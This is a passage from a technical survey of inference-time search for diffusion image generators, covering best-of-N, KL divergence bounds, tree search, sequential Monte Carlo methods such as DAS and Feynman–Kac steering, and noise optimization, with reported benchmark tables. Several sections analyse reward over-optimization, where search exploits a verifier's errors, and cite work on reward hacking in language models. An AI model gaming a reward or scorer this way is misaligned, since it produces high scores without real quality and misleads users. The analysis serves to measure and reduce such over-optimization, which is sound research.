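*Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models for Infrared Data Generation* compared random and zero-order search on thermal street scenes using FID, which does respond to variety. Its generator was a version of FLUX.1-dev fine-tuned on 1,000 infrared images, and each search had enough compute for 12 candidates. FID fell from 74.58 to 66.74 with random search and to 69.15 with zero-order search. Zero-order search raised the target score 63% as much as random search did. A search this small may not lose much variety, in which case zero-order search's ability to preserve variety would help little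 and its slower progress would put it behind.

### How far best-of-N moves from the model

Researchers often use KL divergence to measure how selective a search is. In *Measuring Goodhart's law*, OpenAI uses KL divergence from the original distribution to measure how much optimization has taken place, and separately uses average true quality to measure how well it went.

The KL divergence compares an image's probability with search to its probability without search. It is the logarithm of the ratio of the first probability to the second, averaged over the images the search returns. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

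For best-of-N, the calculation is short. Give each image the model can make a rank u, from 0 for the lowest target score to 1 for the highest. If there are no ties, the rank of a random image is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The winner's rank has density N · u^(N−1), so this is the factor by which the search changes the probability of an image with rank u. Among winners, log u averages −1/N. The average logarithm of the factor is therefore

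log N + (N − 1) × (−1/N) = log N − (N − 1)/N.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula is only an upper bound on the divergence, although many papers on language models had treated it as exact in all cases. Mroueh (2024) extended the proof to continuous outputs in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, so it also applies to images. Beirami and colleagues also showed that the winner beats a single random output on the target score at most N/(N + 1) of the time.

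| N | Largest KL divergence (nats) | Highest win rate on the target score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 80.0% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 98.5% |
| 96 | 3.57 | 99.0% |
| 256 | 4.55 | 99.6% |

In larger pools, doubling the number of candidates adds about 0.7 nats of selection pressure. The search on DrawBench used enough compute for 96 images, so it applied only slightly more selection pressure than best-of-64 would have.

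Ties can make the real divergence much smaller. Beirami and colleagues give the example of a model with two equally likely outputs, where the divergence cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats. If a judge gives its top rating to one image in ten, as in the earlier example, the divergence levels off at log 10, or 2.30 nats, however many candidates the search adds.

### What the bound leaves out

The formula depends on N but not on the verifier. Best-of-64 can shift the output distribution by 3.17 nats whether the verifier judges quality perfectly or scores only the brightness of one pixel, but only the perfect judge improves the pictures.

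Mroueh shows that the divergence does limit the gain in the target score. If extreme scores are no more common than in a normal distribution, the average score can rise by at most

√(2 × KL)

standard deviations. This is 2.5 for best-of-64, close to the actual rise of about 2.3 for normally distributed scores. But the gain in true quality can be anywhere below that or even negative, and Mroueh's analysis shows that overestimation by the verifier reduces it.

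Rare, very large scoring errors are the most dangerous. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* analyzes reinforcement learning that penalizes KL divergence. If the scoring errors are heavy-tailed, meaning extreme overratings are relatively common, a model can get an arbitrarily high score with almost no gain in true quality. If the errors are light-tailed and unrelated to quality, the best model under the penalty does improve in true quality. A user who knows only the KL divergence can't tell which case applies.

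The same KL divergence can also correspond to different degrees of over-optimization in different methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) studied language models in a synthetic setup where a "gold-standard" reward model, rather than people, supplied the labels. Reinforcement learning reached the same stages of improvement and over-optimization at a higher KL divergence than best-of-N. But the relationship between the target score and the gold score was similar for the two methods. Comparing the target score with a held-out score therefore gives a better warning of over-optimization than KL divergence alone.

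### Selection compared with fine-tuning

Search leaves the generator unchanged, which gives it a protection that training lacks. In *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (2023), Clark, Vicol and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 to make images with higher aesthetic scores. The images improved at first, but the model eventually collapsed to making very similar high-scoring pictures. Clark and colleagues took the collapse as a sign of faults in the reward.

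*Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) gives a different cause for the collapse. It proves that maximizing the average reward leads to collapse even if the reward has no faults. If one image has the highest reward, a model trained only to maximize reward does best by producing only that image. Likewise, best-of-N search over a very large pool returns the highest-scoring image the model can produce, or something close to it, every time. A better verifier selects a better image but does not restore the variety.

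At ordinary budgets, best-of-N stays far from that point. It can only return one of its N candidates, so it can make an image at most N times as likely as it would be from a single random seed. A defect that appears once in a million seeds will appear at most about once in 15,000 results of best-of-64. Fine-tuning has no such limit, since it can make outputs common that the original model almost never produced. Ma and colleagues say this difference is why their searches avoided the collapse that Clark and colleagues saw.

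But an image that the model could already produce isn't necessarily a good one. Generators sometimes draw six fingers or merge two animals even without any search, and in the first section's example, a defect that appears in one seed in a hundred ended up in the winning image in almost half of the best-of-64 searches. Limiting the search to images the model could already produce protects only against defects far rarer than that.

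### Tree search

A search can also discard poor candidates before finishing them. *Inference-time Scaling of Diffusion Models through Classical Search* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) treats denoising as a tree in which each partly denoised image can branch into several continuations. Its breadth-first search advances many images together, scores their previews, and either drops the worst or gives more continuations to the best. Its depth-first search follows one image at a time. If the preview score falls below a threshold, the search adds noise to return to an earlier stage and tries again, up to a fixed number of times.

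Depth-first search needed up to half as much compute as best-of-N on prompts from T2I-CompBench. It also used more compute on difficult prompts without needing them labeled, because poor previews trigger more attempts. However, Zhang and colleagues used the benchmark's own graders as verifiers, so the result shows that the method finds high scores efficiently, but not whether the pictures improved by any other measure.

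A more efficient search can also find a verifier's mistakes with fewer candidates. If a search picks the best of 4 continuations at each of five stages, each stage can add up to 0.64 nats, for a total of up to 3.2. That is about the same as best-of-64, from only 20 partial candidates. Beirami and colleagues report a similar saving for language models, where choosing the best continuation one block at a time generally needs a tenth as many candidates for a comparable result. Best-of-N limits how much more likely an image can become, but that limit does not apply to these repeated choices, so a tree search with 20 candidates can apply more selection pressure than choosing among 20 independent seeds.

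Zhang and colleagues warn that image classifiers are prone to adversarial examples, and that the samples their method generates could be used to attack verifiers. They tested a remedy on ImageNet with an unconditional generator, which does not take a class as input. One classifier's gradients steered each image towards the requested class, and either the same classifier or a second one chose among the results. A third classifier measured accuracy.

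| Candidates | Accuracy with one verifier | Accuracy with two verifiers | FID with one | FID with two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25.6% | 29.7% | 188.5 | 178.4 |
| 4 | 31.8% | 37.5% | 171.5 | 151.2 |
| 8 | 35.8% | 49.2% | 155.7 | 127.8 |

Two verifiers with 4 candidates did better than one verifier with 8. The advantage of using two grew from 4 percentage points to 13 as the pool grew, as we would expect if the second verifier rejected images that the first had wrongly scored highly. These figures are averages over only two classes, and both verifiers were vision transformers, so they may share some errors. The results still support using a different verifier for the final choice whenever an earlier stage has selected for high scores.

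Ramesh and Mardani (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models via Noise Trajectory Search*, tried Monte Carlo tree search, which estimates how promising each branch is by following it to the end many times. They concluded that it needed too much computation to be practical. Their alternative, which needs less computation, tries widely different noises at the first and last steps and refines the best noise found so far at the steps in between. They report that it scored at least as well as the full tree search.

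### Comparing searches by time

Comparing search methods by NFE favours tree search, because NFE excludes calls to the verifier. Rawal and colleagues compared the methods by running time on the same hardware, allowing up to 300 seconds per prompt. With the small generator Wan2.1 1.3B, breadth-first search slightly outperformed best-of-N at large NFE budgets. Given equal time, it fell behind because it had to stop repeatedly to call the verifier and so explored fewer candidates.

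The next table gives their results for FLUX.1-dev. Each number is the average benchmark score over the whole period, so a method does well by finding good images early and continuing to improve. Flash-BoN, Rawal and colleagues' own method, is best-of-N with drafts that take less compute. It makes each draft by skipping some of the network's layers and estimating the outputs of others from earlier steps, then finishes only the best draft at full quality.

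| Search | GenAI-Bench | GenEval | UniGenBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-order | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.49 |
| Depth-first | 0.51 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Breadth-first | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| Best-of-N | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| Flash-BoN | 0.68 | 0.47 | 0.61 |

Plain best-of-N beat all three guided searches on every benchmark and with both Wan2.1 generators. The benchmarks' measures were separate from the verifier, so these results are better evidence of improvement than a higher score from the verifier would be.

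Two features of the test put the guided searches at a disadvantage. The main verifier was a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters, and each call to it can take longer than a denoising step. Frequent checks would take much less time with a fast scorer such as ImageReward, but fast scorers are often inaccurate on previews. FLUX.1-dev also uses an ODE sampler, which always continues the same partly denoised image in the same way. Rawal and colleagues therefore had to add randomness to get different continuations, and too much randomness reduces image quality.

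Breadth-first search was most competitive on prompts about counting and attributes, where a partly formed image already contains useful evidence. It did worse on prompts with negation, such as a plate without a banana, because these depend on the whole picture. Best-of-N is the sensible starting point for most users because it needs no step size, threshold or branching schedule, and it produces a pool of independent images they can use to decide how many candidates to use.

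### When to stop

One rule is to stop at the first image whose target score passes a threshold. If one image in ten passes, the search needs ten candidates on average, and its KL divergence is log 10, or 2.30 nats, even when an unlucky run takes fifty. Setting the threshold too high can increase the share of returned images that are defective. If one seed in a hundred produces a defective image that always passes, and one seed in ten passes overall, 10% of the returned images are defective. With a higher threshold that only one seed in fifty passes, the share rises to 50%.

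Neither the threshold nor the target score shows where over-optimization begins. That takes held-out scores on a set of trial prompts:

1. Generate a large pool for each of about 200 prompts that resemble the intended use.
2. Use the pool formula from the previous section to calculate the average held-out score for N = 1, 4, 16, 64 and so on.
3. Find the N with the highest average.
4. Choose the smallest N whose average is within one standard error of that peak, using the differences between the two on each prompt to calculate the error.
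5. Check the chosen N against no search on new prompts, with another held-out verifier or with people.

Here is an invented result, in standard deviations above no search:

| N | Target score | Held-out score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.0 | 0.31 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 0.44 |
| 64 | 2.3 | 0.47 |
| 256 | 2.8 | 0.36 |

The held-out score peaks at 64. If the difference of 0.03 between 16 and 64 has a standard error of 0.04, the rule selects 16, which uses a quarter of the compute and is less likely to exploit the verifier's errors. If the held-out score were still rising at 256, the user could keep searching as far as the budget allows. If it never rose above the score without search, the user would need another verifier, because no stopping point would help.

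The user should then keep this N for real prompts and not use the held-out verifier during those searches, because the search would then optimize for it too. Anyone who needs several different images per prompt should also calculate the Vendi Score of the winners at each N, and choose a smaller N if variety falls before the held-out score does. The user needs to repeat the trial after changing the generator, verifier or search algorithm, because a number that is safe for independent seeds may not be safe for rounds of local search.

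## Resampling partly denoised images in proportion to reward

A search for the highest score optimizes the reward more strongly with every candidate it adds, so the user has to know when to stop. Another group of methods sets the strength of optimization in advance. They define a target distribution in which high-scoring images are more common than in the original model, and then try to draw images from it. The paper on one of these methods has the words "without Reward Over-optimization" in its title.

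### The reward-tilted distribution

Let p₀ be the distribution of images that the unmodified model makes for a prompt, and let r(x) be the reward, which is the verifier's score for image x. The target is the distribution p that maximizes

average reward − α · KL(p ‖ p₀).

The KL divergence measures how far p has moved from the model, as it did for best-of-N, and α is the penalty per nat of divergence. With α = 0.2, each nat offsets 0.2 points of average reward. Without this penalty, the best p would produce only the highest-scoring image.

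The solution is

p*(x) = p₀(x) · exp(r(x)/α) / Z,

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof is short. By the definition of KL divergence,

KL(p ‖ p*) = KL(p ‖ p₀) − (average reward)/α + log Z.

Multiplying by −α and rearranging gives

average reward − α · KL(p ‖ p₀) = α log Z − α · KL(p ‖ p*).

The term α log Z is the same for every p. The divergence on the right is zero if p equals p* and positive otherwise, so p* is the best choice. Researchers call p* the reward-tilted distribution.

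Tilting multiplies the odds of one image relative to another by exp(difference in reward / α). With α = 0.2, scoring 0.2 points higher multiplies an image's odds by 2.7, and scoring 1 point higher multiplies them by 148. The same α can therefore be mild for one verifier and extreme for another whose scores are more spread out.

If the model's rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, tilting raises the average reward by s²/α and produces a KL divergence of s²/(2α²). That increase is the largest that Mroueh's bound allows for that divergence. Tilting needs a divergence of about 2.7 nats to match best-of-64's gain of 2.3 standard deviations, while best-of-64 needs 3.17 nats. Tilting is slightly more efficient in this sense whether or not the reward is right.

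### Advancing, weighting and resampling

The obvious way to draw from the tilted distribution is to generate many images and pick one with probability proportional to exp(r/α). This wastes most of the work when good images are rare. Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) spreads the selection over the denoising process instead. It works with several partly denoised images, called particles:

1. Draw N starting noises.
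2. Advance every particle by one or more denoising steps.
3. Score a preview of each particle and convert the score into a weight.
4. Draw N new particles from the current ones, with probabilities proportional to their weights. Heavy particles may get several copies, and light ones tend to drop out.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until no noise is left.

The search gains nothing from copies of a particle unless they develop differently after step 4. An SDE sampler provides the necessary randomness, but Holderrieth, Singer and colleagues (2025) point out in *GLASS Flows* that it is less efficient than the ODE samplers most people use. Their alternative, which needs no retraining, draws fresh noise once at the start of each move between two noise levels, then follows an ODE for the rest of the move. They report that it produces images as good as those from ordinary ODE sampling and improves text-to-image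 results when combined with SMC.

### Tempering

Suppose four particles have predicted rewards of 5.5, 5.8, 6.0 and 6.6, and α is 0.2. The table compares full-strength weights, exp(r/α), with weights computed from only a fifth of the reward, exp(0.2 · r/α).

| Predicted reward | 5.5 | 5.8 | 6.0 | 6.6 | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full strength | 0.4% | 1.7% | 4.6% | 93.3% | 1.15 |
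| Tempered to 0.2 | 14% | 19% | 24% | 43% | 3.4 |

The effective sample size is 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights. It equals 4 when four particles have equal weights and 1 when one particle has all the weight.

At full strength, four independent draws all pick the 6.6 particle about 75% of the time. With tempering, this happens 3% of the time, and an average of 2.6 of the four particles survive.

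The 6.6 may be wrong early in denoising because verifiers rate blurry previews inaccurately. A sampler that commits to one particle at that point may therefore choose the wrong one. Tempering gives the reward little weight at first and more as the previews become clearer.

### How DAS works

Kim, Kim and Park (2025), in *Test-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models without Reward Over-optimization*, combined tempering with SMC in a method called Diffusion Alignment as Sampling (DAS). At each step, DAS aims for the distribution

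π(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(λ · r̂(x)/α),

where p is the model's own distribution of partly denoised images at that step, r̂ is the reward of the preview, and λ rises from 0 to 1. In most of their experiments, λ after k steps was 1.008^k − 1, up to a maximum of 1. Over 100 steps, this gives 0.22 after step 25, 0.49 after step 50 and 0.82 after step 75. At the last step the preview is the finished image and λ is 1, so the target is the reward-tilted distribution.

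DAS also steers each particle instead of waiting for resampling to remove the bad ones. An ordinary SDE step draws the next noisy image from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². DAS shifts the mean in the direction that raises the predicted reward:

new mean = μ + σ² · (λ/α) · gradient of r̂.

This means that the verifier has to be differentiable. For other rewards, Kim and colleagues train a differentiable approximation from scored images.

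The weight then corrects for the shift:

weight = [p(new | old) / m(new | old)] · exp((λ_new · r̂_new − λ_old · r̂_old)/α).

Here p(new | old) is the probability density of the move under the original model, and m(new | old) is its density under the shifted version. If the gradient pushes a particle to a place the original model would rarely move it, the first factor is small and lowers the particle's weight. The second factor raises the weight of particles whose predicted reward has increased.

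DAS multiplies these weights from step to step and resamples only when the effective sample size falls below a threshold. This avoids discarding particles when their weights are still similar.

### What the proofs say

Kim and colleagues prove two results about DAS. The first is that as the number of particles grows without limit, averages over the weighted particles converge to averages under the tilted distribution. They assume that the reward and its gradient are bounded and that the noisy images stay within a bounded region. Gaussian noise is unbounded, but they argue that cutting off its extreme tail would make no practical difference.

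The second result is an upper limit on the variance of the random error when the number of particles is large. Tempering never raises this limit, which makes it plausible that tempering helps. But the result compares only the limits, so the actual variance could still be higher with tempering in a particular case.

Neither result shows how close 4 or 16 particles come to the target. Both also take the reward as given, so they would hold equally well for a bad verifier.

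### Tests on Stable Diffusion

The main experiments used Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 100 denoising steps and 16 particles. Kim and colleagues later repeated the PickScore test on the larger SDXL with 4 particles. They measured variety with the entropy of the images' CLIP embeddings and with LPIPS, which uses a neural network to estimate how different two images look. Higher is better in every column.

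| Generator | PickScore (target) | HPSv2 | ImageReward | CLIP entropy | LPIPS distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.220 | 0.284 | 0.41 | 46.0 | 0.662 |
| With DAS | 0.256 | 0.303 | 1.06 | 46.0 | 0.647 |
| SDXL | 0.225 | 0.285 | 0.82 | 46.1 | 0.568 |
| With DAS | 0.255 | 0.306 | 1.40 | 46.1 | 0.608 |

Both held-out scores rose and variety hardly changed. The rise in ImageReward is the stronger evidence, since HPSv2 and PickScore are both built on CLIP and their scores tend to agree. Kim and colleagues show example images of the improvement but do not report a blind comparison by people.

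They also used the LAION aesthetic score as the target, with animal names as prompts. Fine-tuned generators reached high aesthetic scores but did badly on the held-out scores and on variety. Simpler methods that follow the reward's gradient without resampling kept their variety but barely raised the target score. DAS did well on both the target score and variety.

The most informative experiment removed tempering. Without it, the sampler over-optimized the aesthetic score and had low ImageReward scores even with 32 particles. With tempering, 4 or 8 particles were enough for high scores on both, and three different schedules for λ worked about equally well. Both versions have the same final target, the tilted distribution, so the difference must come from the path to it. One likely reason is that a full-strength gradient from a blurry preview pushes the noisy image away from anything the model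 saw in training. Kim and colleagues measured this kind of deviation and found less of it with tempering.

DAS also beat best-of-N and a simpler form of SMC at equal compute, with 1 to 128 particles. That comparison used PickScore as the target and HPSv2 as the only held-out score, so part of the advantage could come from biases the two scores share.

### The online test

In another experiment, Kim and colleagues treated the aesthetic score as an unknown function that each method could query only 1,024 times. Each method made images, received their scores, trained its own approximation of the score, and used it to make better images. They compared DAS with SEIKO, which fine-tunes the generator after each round. They tested two versions of each method, which differ in how they estimate the approximation's uncertainty.

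| Measure | DAS-UCB | SEIKO-UCB | DAS-Bootstrap | SEIKO-Bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic (target) | 6.77 | 6.88 | 6.73 | 6.51 |
| ImageReward | 1.25 | −0.31 | 1.27 | −1.01 |
| HPSv2 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| LPIPS distance | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| CLIP entropy | 41.1 | 38.5 | 40.6 | 40.4 |

SEIKO-UCB and DAS-UCB reached almost the same aesthetic score, but DAS-UCB's ImageReward score was 1.56 points higher, so it kept far more of what the prompt asked for. SEIKO changes the generator's weights and DAS does not, so the result is evidence that sampling over-optimizes less than fine-tuning. The test did not include best-of-N, which also leaves the weights unchanged.

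### Feynman–Kac steering

Many verifiers have no usable gradient, and calculating one takes a lot of time. Singhal, Horvitz and colleagues (2025), in *A General Framework for Inference-time Scaling and Steering of Diffusion Models*, left the denoising steps unchanged and relied on resampling alone. They call the method Feynman–Kac (FK) steering. It weights particles with functions called potentials, and any potentials will do if their product over the whole process equals exp(r/α). They tested three:

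- The difference potential, exp((r̂_new − r̂_old)/α), favours particles whose predicted reward has just risen.
- The max potential, exp(highest r̂ so far / α), favours particles that have had the best preview at any point.
- The sum potential, exp(sum of all r̂ so far / α), favours particles with consistently good previews.

For the max and sum potentials, a final correction divides out the extra weight from the earlier rounds.

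Suppose α is 0.5, one particle's predicted reward stays at 1.9, and another's rises from 0.4 to 0.9. The difference potential gives the second particle 2.7 times the weight of the first, because the first particle's reward of 1.9 was already counted in an earlier round. The max potential gives the first particle 7.4 times the weight of the second, and favors it in a similar way every round. The final correction can lower the weight of the surviving particles, but it can't bring back those that earlier rounds removed.

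Singhal and colleagues used ImageReward as the target. They ran the search with four particles, α = 0.1 and the max potential, and resampled every 20 steps. They returned the particle with the highest reward and compared it with the best of four independent images. The search did not use GenEval or the human preference score HPS.

| Generator | GenEval, no search | Best-of-4 | FK steering | HPS, no search | Best-of-4 | FK steering |
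|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.441 | 0.546 | 0.549 | 0.245 | 0.256 | 0.263 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.448 | 0.524 | 0.546 | 0.245 | 0.265 | 0.263 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.510 | 0.617 | 0.629 | 0.253 | 0.263 | 0.268 |
| SDXL | 0.557 | 0.635 | 0.649 | 0.289 | 0.296 | 0.302 |

FK steering had the best GenEval result with every generator, but best-of-4 achieved 77% to 97% of the same improvement. Steering four particles on Stable Diffusion 1.5 took 8.1 seconds, compared with 7.3 seconds for generating four independent images.

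Returning the highest-scoring particle also favors reward more strongly than the tilted distribution does. A faithful sampler would pick a particle at random according to the weights. Taking the maximum instead adds a small best-of-N search at the end.

Better previews can matter as much as the choice of potential. In a separate test on ImageNet classes, with four particles and the difference potential, the average probability of the requested class was 0.59 when an ordinary classifier scored the previews and 0.88 with a classifier trained on noisy images. Singhal and colleagues name the need for a strong reward function as a limitation of their method.

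### When the survivors share an ancestor

Resampling can't create new starting noise, so the number of original particles with surviving descendants can only stay the same or fall. *VASR* (2026), a study of resampling in diffusion models, calls this loss of diversity the main obstacle to good samples.

Particles can come to descend from the same starting noise even when the verifier has no preference. Suppose four particles always have equal weights and the sampler resamples them five times by independent random draws. Any two of the final particles then have a 76% chance of sharing their starting noise. Resampling only when the weights have become unequal avoids this. So does systematic resampling. With N particles, it gives one with weight w N · w copies, rounded up or down at random, so four equal particles get exactly one copy each.

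Resampling can still remove particles when their weights are unequal. *Chopthin-Consensus Power Sampling* (2026), which studies language models, notes that if a particle's N · w is below 1, systematic resampling deletes it with probability 1 − N · w. In the example with predicted rewards of 5.5 to 6.6, systematic resampling would delete the particle with the lowest reward 98% of the time at full strength and 43% of the time with tempering.

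The effective sample size does not show the loss, because resampling gives every particle the same weight. This returns the effective sample size to its maximum even if all the particles are copies of one. *Keep the Lineages Alive* (2026), another study of text generation, gives an example with four particles. The one with the highest weight leads to a wrong answer, and resampling removes another that would have led to the right one. The loss can therefore also hurt a user who wants only one image, because the good alternative may be gone by the time the verifier scores a clear image.

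Singhal and colleagues measured the loss of diversity on Stable Diffusion 1.5 using the average squared distance between the four particles' CLIP embeddings. They used the difference potential and averaged GenEval scores over all four particles.

| Setting | GenEval | Variety |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.448 | 0.312 |
| α = 0.5, resampling throughout | 0.511 | 0.225 |
| α = 0.1, resampling throughout | 0.522 | 0.104 |
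| α = 0.1, resampling mostly early | 0.486 | 0.146 |

The milder setting, α = 0.5, achieved 85% of the improvement in GenEval and lost 28% of the variety, while the stronger one lost 67%. Resampling early gave the copies more time to diverge, but it relied on blurrier previews and improved accuracy less. The max potential reduced variety more than the difference potential.

*Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) found the same trade-off in generated sequences. Its SMC sampler reached high rewards only with settings that made the final particles more alike, although the KL term in its target is meant to prevent reward hacking.

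Someone who needs several different images is therefore better off taking one from each of several runs. Four runs of four particles use as much compute as one run of 16 and always start from four unrelated groups of noises.

### Learning where to send the particles

Two studies from May 2026 try to get closer to the tilted distribution with few particles. In *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models via Trust-Region Iterative Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) train a small network to steer particles towards high rewards before the sampler weights them. For each noisy image, the ideal steering function gives the average of exp(r/α) over all the finished images that image could lead to. With this function, every particle would have the same weight and resampling would be unnecessary.

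Nobody can calculate the ideal function for an image generator, so the network learns an approximation over several rounds. Early rounds are unstable because a few particles carry nearly all the weight. The method therefore uses a trust region, which limits how far the sampler can move in each round. Among all distributions within a fixed KL divergence of the current sampler, it aims for the one closest to the tilted distribution. It does this by raising every weight to a power between 0 and 1, which is tempering again, this time between rounds of learning. How far the sampler eventually moves from the original model still depends on α, because the trust region limits only individual rounds.

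With ImageReward as the target on Stable Diffusion 1.5, the results were:

| Search | Images generated | ImageReward (target) | GenEval | HPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.233 | 0.428 | 0.246 |
| Best-of-N | 8 | 0.945 | 0.670 | 0.276 |
| FK steering | 8 | 0.930 | 0.630 | 0.270 |
| Trust region | 8, in two rounds of 4 | 0.979 | 0.601 | 0.270 |

The trust-region method had the highest target score, but best-of-8 did better on both held-out measures. Compared with best-of-8, the trust-region method scored 0.034 higher on ImageReward and 0.069 lower on GenEval. Wang and colleagues consider its GenEval score comparable to that of FK steering and take this as a sign that prompt fidelity did not drop much. But the differences from best-of-8 are what over-optimization would produce. FK steering also did worse than best-of-N here, which contradicts Singhal and colleagues' results on the same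 generator. Steering's advantage over best-of-N is evidently small enough to depend on the details of the test.

### Searching for better starting noises

The other study, *Parallel Tempering Initial Sampling in Inference-Time Reward Alignment* (Oh, Kim and Lee, 2026), focuses on the first step. SMC starts from ordinary noise. If only one noise in a thousand leads to the layout a user wants, 16 particles have a 1.6% chance of including one, and resampling can't add one later. Oh, Kim and Lee prove that when the reward strongly favours such a rare group, the KL divergence between ordinary noise and the ideal starting noise grows at least in proportion to log(1/share), where the share is the fraction of noises in the group. The number of particles needed can grow exponentially with this divergence. They argue that DAS has the same problem because tempering does not change where its particles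 start.

Their method, PATHS, runs four searches over the starting noise side by side. Each changes its noise a little at a time and accepts or rejects the change at random, in a way that favours higher predicted rewards. The first, "cold" search uses α, and hotter ones use α multiplied by a temperature T, such as 2, 4 or 8. A hot search pays less attention to the reward, so it moves freely between very different layouts, while a cold search can get stuck on a mediocre one. Every few steps, neighbouring searches may exchange their noises with probability

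min(1, exp[(1/T_cold − 1/T_hot) · (r̂_hot − r̂_cold)/α]).

The exchange always happens if the hot search has found a better noise. With α = 0.2 and temperatures of 1 and 2, it happens 78% of the time if the hot search's noise is 0.1 points worse, and 8% of the time if it is 1 point worse. SMC then starts from the noises the cold search has collected.

Oh and colleagues tested PATHS on FLUX.1-schnell, a version of FLUX.1 that needs few steps, and gave every method 1,000 reward evaluations. The task was to place objects in given positions, and the object detector Grounding DINO provided the target score. "Separate searches" means running four searches without exchanges and using the noises from the best one.

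| Prompts | Method | Layout score (target) | ImageReward | VQAScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 simple | DAS | 0.344 | 0.879 | 0.885 |
| 30 simple | Separate searches | 0.428 | 0.856 | 0.893 |
| 30 simple | PATHS | 0.450 | 0.820 | 0.858 |
| 20 complex | DAS | 0.226 | 0.861 | 0.608 |
| 20 complex | Separate searches | 0.265 | 0.781 | 0.588 |
| 20 complex | PATHS | 0.266 | 1.411 | 0.706 |

On complex prompts, PATHS improved both held-out scores considerably. On simple prompts, it had the highest target score of the three but the lowest held-out scores. The prompt sets are small, so the differences may be partly chance. But the pattern is plausible, because a better sampler can also find a detector's mistakes more reliably. Ordinary noise already leads to good layouts on simple prompts, so further gains in the target score are more likely to come from those mistakes.

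### Does this prevent over-optimization?

The KL term limits how far the images drift from the model, but it treats deserved and undeserved rewards alike. If quality and error are independent and vary equally, half of the gain in reward is error, exactly as with best-of-N. Rare large errors are again worse. Suppose one seed in a hundred gives a defective image that the verifier scores one point above all the others, which have equal scores. The share of defective images under the exact tilted distribution then depends on α:

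| α | Share of defective images |
|---|---|
| No tilting | 1% |
| 1 | 3% |
| 0.5 | 7% |
| 0.2 | 60% |
| 0.1 | 99.6% |

Perfect sampling at α = 0.2 would therefore return a defective image more often than the first section's best-of-64 search, which did so 47% of the time.

DAS shows a milder version of this when the reward omits part of the prompt. Kim and colleagues combined the aesthetic score with CLIPScore in various proportions for the prompt "classic cars on a city street with people and a dog". DAS consistently drew the dog only when the aesthetic score, which ignores the prompt, had less than 0.9 of the weight.

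The values of α in the DAS experiments also suggest that the KL term has little effect. Kim and colleagues used 0.01 for the aesthetic score, so scoring 0.1 points higher than another image multiplies an image's relative probability by 22,000. If aesthetic scores for a prompt were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.3, the tilted distribution's average would be 9 points above the model's own, on a scale that ends at 10. Real scores can't follow a normal distribution that far, but the target is clearly extreme. DAS's averages stayed below 8, so its particles probably stop well short of the target. This and the gradual schedule may contribute as much to the variety in its images as the KL term does.

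α also has to come from somewhere. Kim and colleagues recommend a grid search, first over powers of ten from 0.1 to 0.0001 and then over finer values, and they settled on 0.0001 for PickScore. Research on language models likewise treats the strength of the tilt as something to tune. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives conditions under which pushing an imperfect reward too far must reduce true quality. It presents a sampler that comes very close to the tilted distribution, along with a separate procedure for choosing how hard to push. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, combine several reward models and calibrate their weights to reduce reward hacking, which would be unnecessary if tilting alone prevented it.

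The evidence supports the claim that DAS over-optimizes less than fine-tuning or untempered SMC does with the same reward. This is narrower than the claim in the DAS paper's title.

The user can choose α in the same way as N, by trying several values and comparing held-out scores on prompts like those they care about. A natural scale for α is s, the standard deviation of the verifier's scores across seeds. If rewards are normally distributed, the target distribution's mean reward is one standard deviation higher than the base model's at α = s and two higher at α = s/2, which is close to the gain from best-of-64. A sampler with few particles may fall short of these gains, so the best α in the trial may be smaller. In that case, the user should repeat the trial before adding particles, because more particles bring the images closer to the target, and a very small α that is harmless with 4 particles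 can be harmful with 64.

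## Optimizing the noise with reward gradients

DAS uses the verifier's gradient to nudge each particle, then corrects for the nudge with weights. A more direct method repeatedly changes a single noise sample in the direction that raises the score. This can produce scores that no realistic number of seeds would reach. It can also make the noise unlike any the generator was trained on, so researchers have proposed several ways to constrain the optimization.

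### Backpropagating through the sampler

The sampler turns a noise z into an image G(z), and the verifier turns the image into a score r(G(z)). If every calculation on the way is differentiable, backpropagation can work backwards from the score, through the verifier and each denoising step, to find how a small change in each number of the noise would change the score. One step of the search is

z_new = z + step size × gradient of r(G(z)).

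The program then generates the new image and repeats the process.

*Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization* (Tang, Peng et al., 2024) calls this Direct Noise Optimization (DNO). It uses a 50-step SDE sampler and adjusts both the starting noise and the noise added at every step. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, each noise tensor has 4 × 64 × 64 = 16,384 numbers, so the search adjusts more than 800,000 numbers in total. This raised the score faster than adjusting only the starting noise of an ODE sampler. If the verifier has no gradient, DNO can estimate one from the scores of a few nearby images, then backpropagate through the sampler to the noise as usual.

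DNO raised the average aesthetic score from 5.37 to 7.20 in three minutes per image, and to 8.59 in its longest run. Best-of-N reached 6.53 in ten minutes, enough time for about 300 images. If scores are normally distributed, these figures imply that about one seed in 300,000 would score at least 7.20, and one in hundreds of trillions would score at least 8.59. Best-of-N can make an image at most N times as likely as the model does, but gradient search has no such limit.

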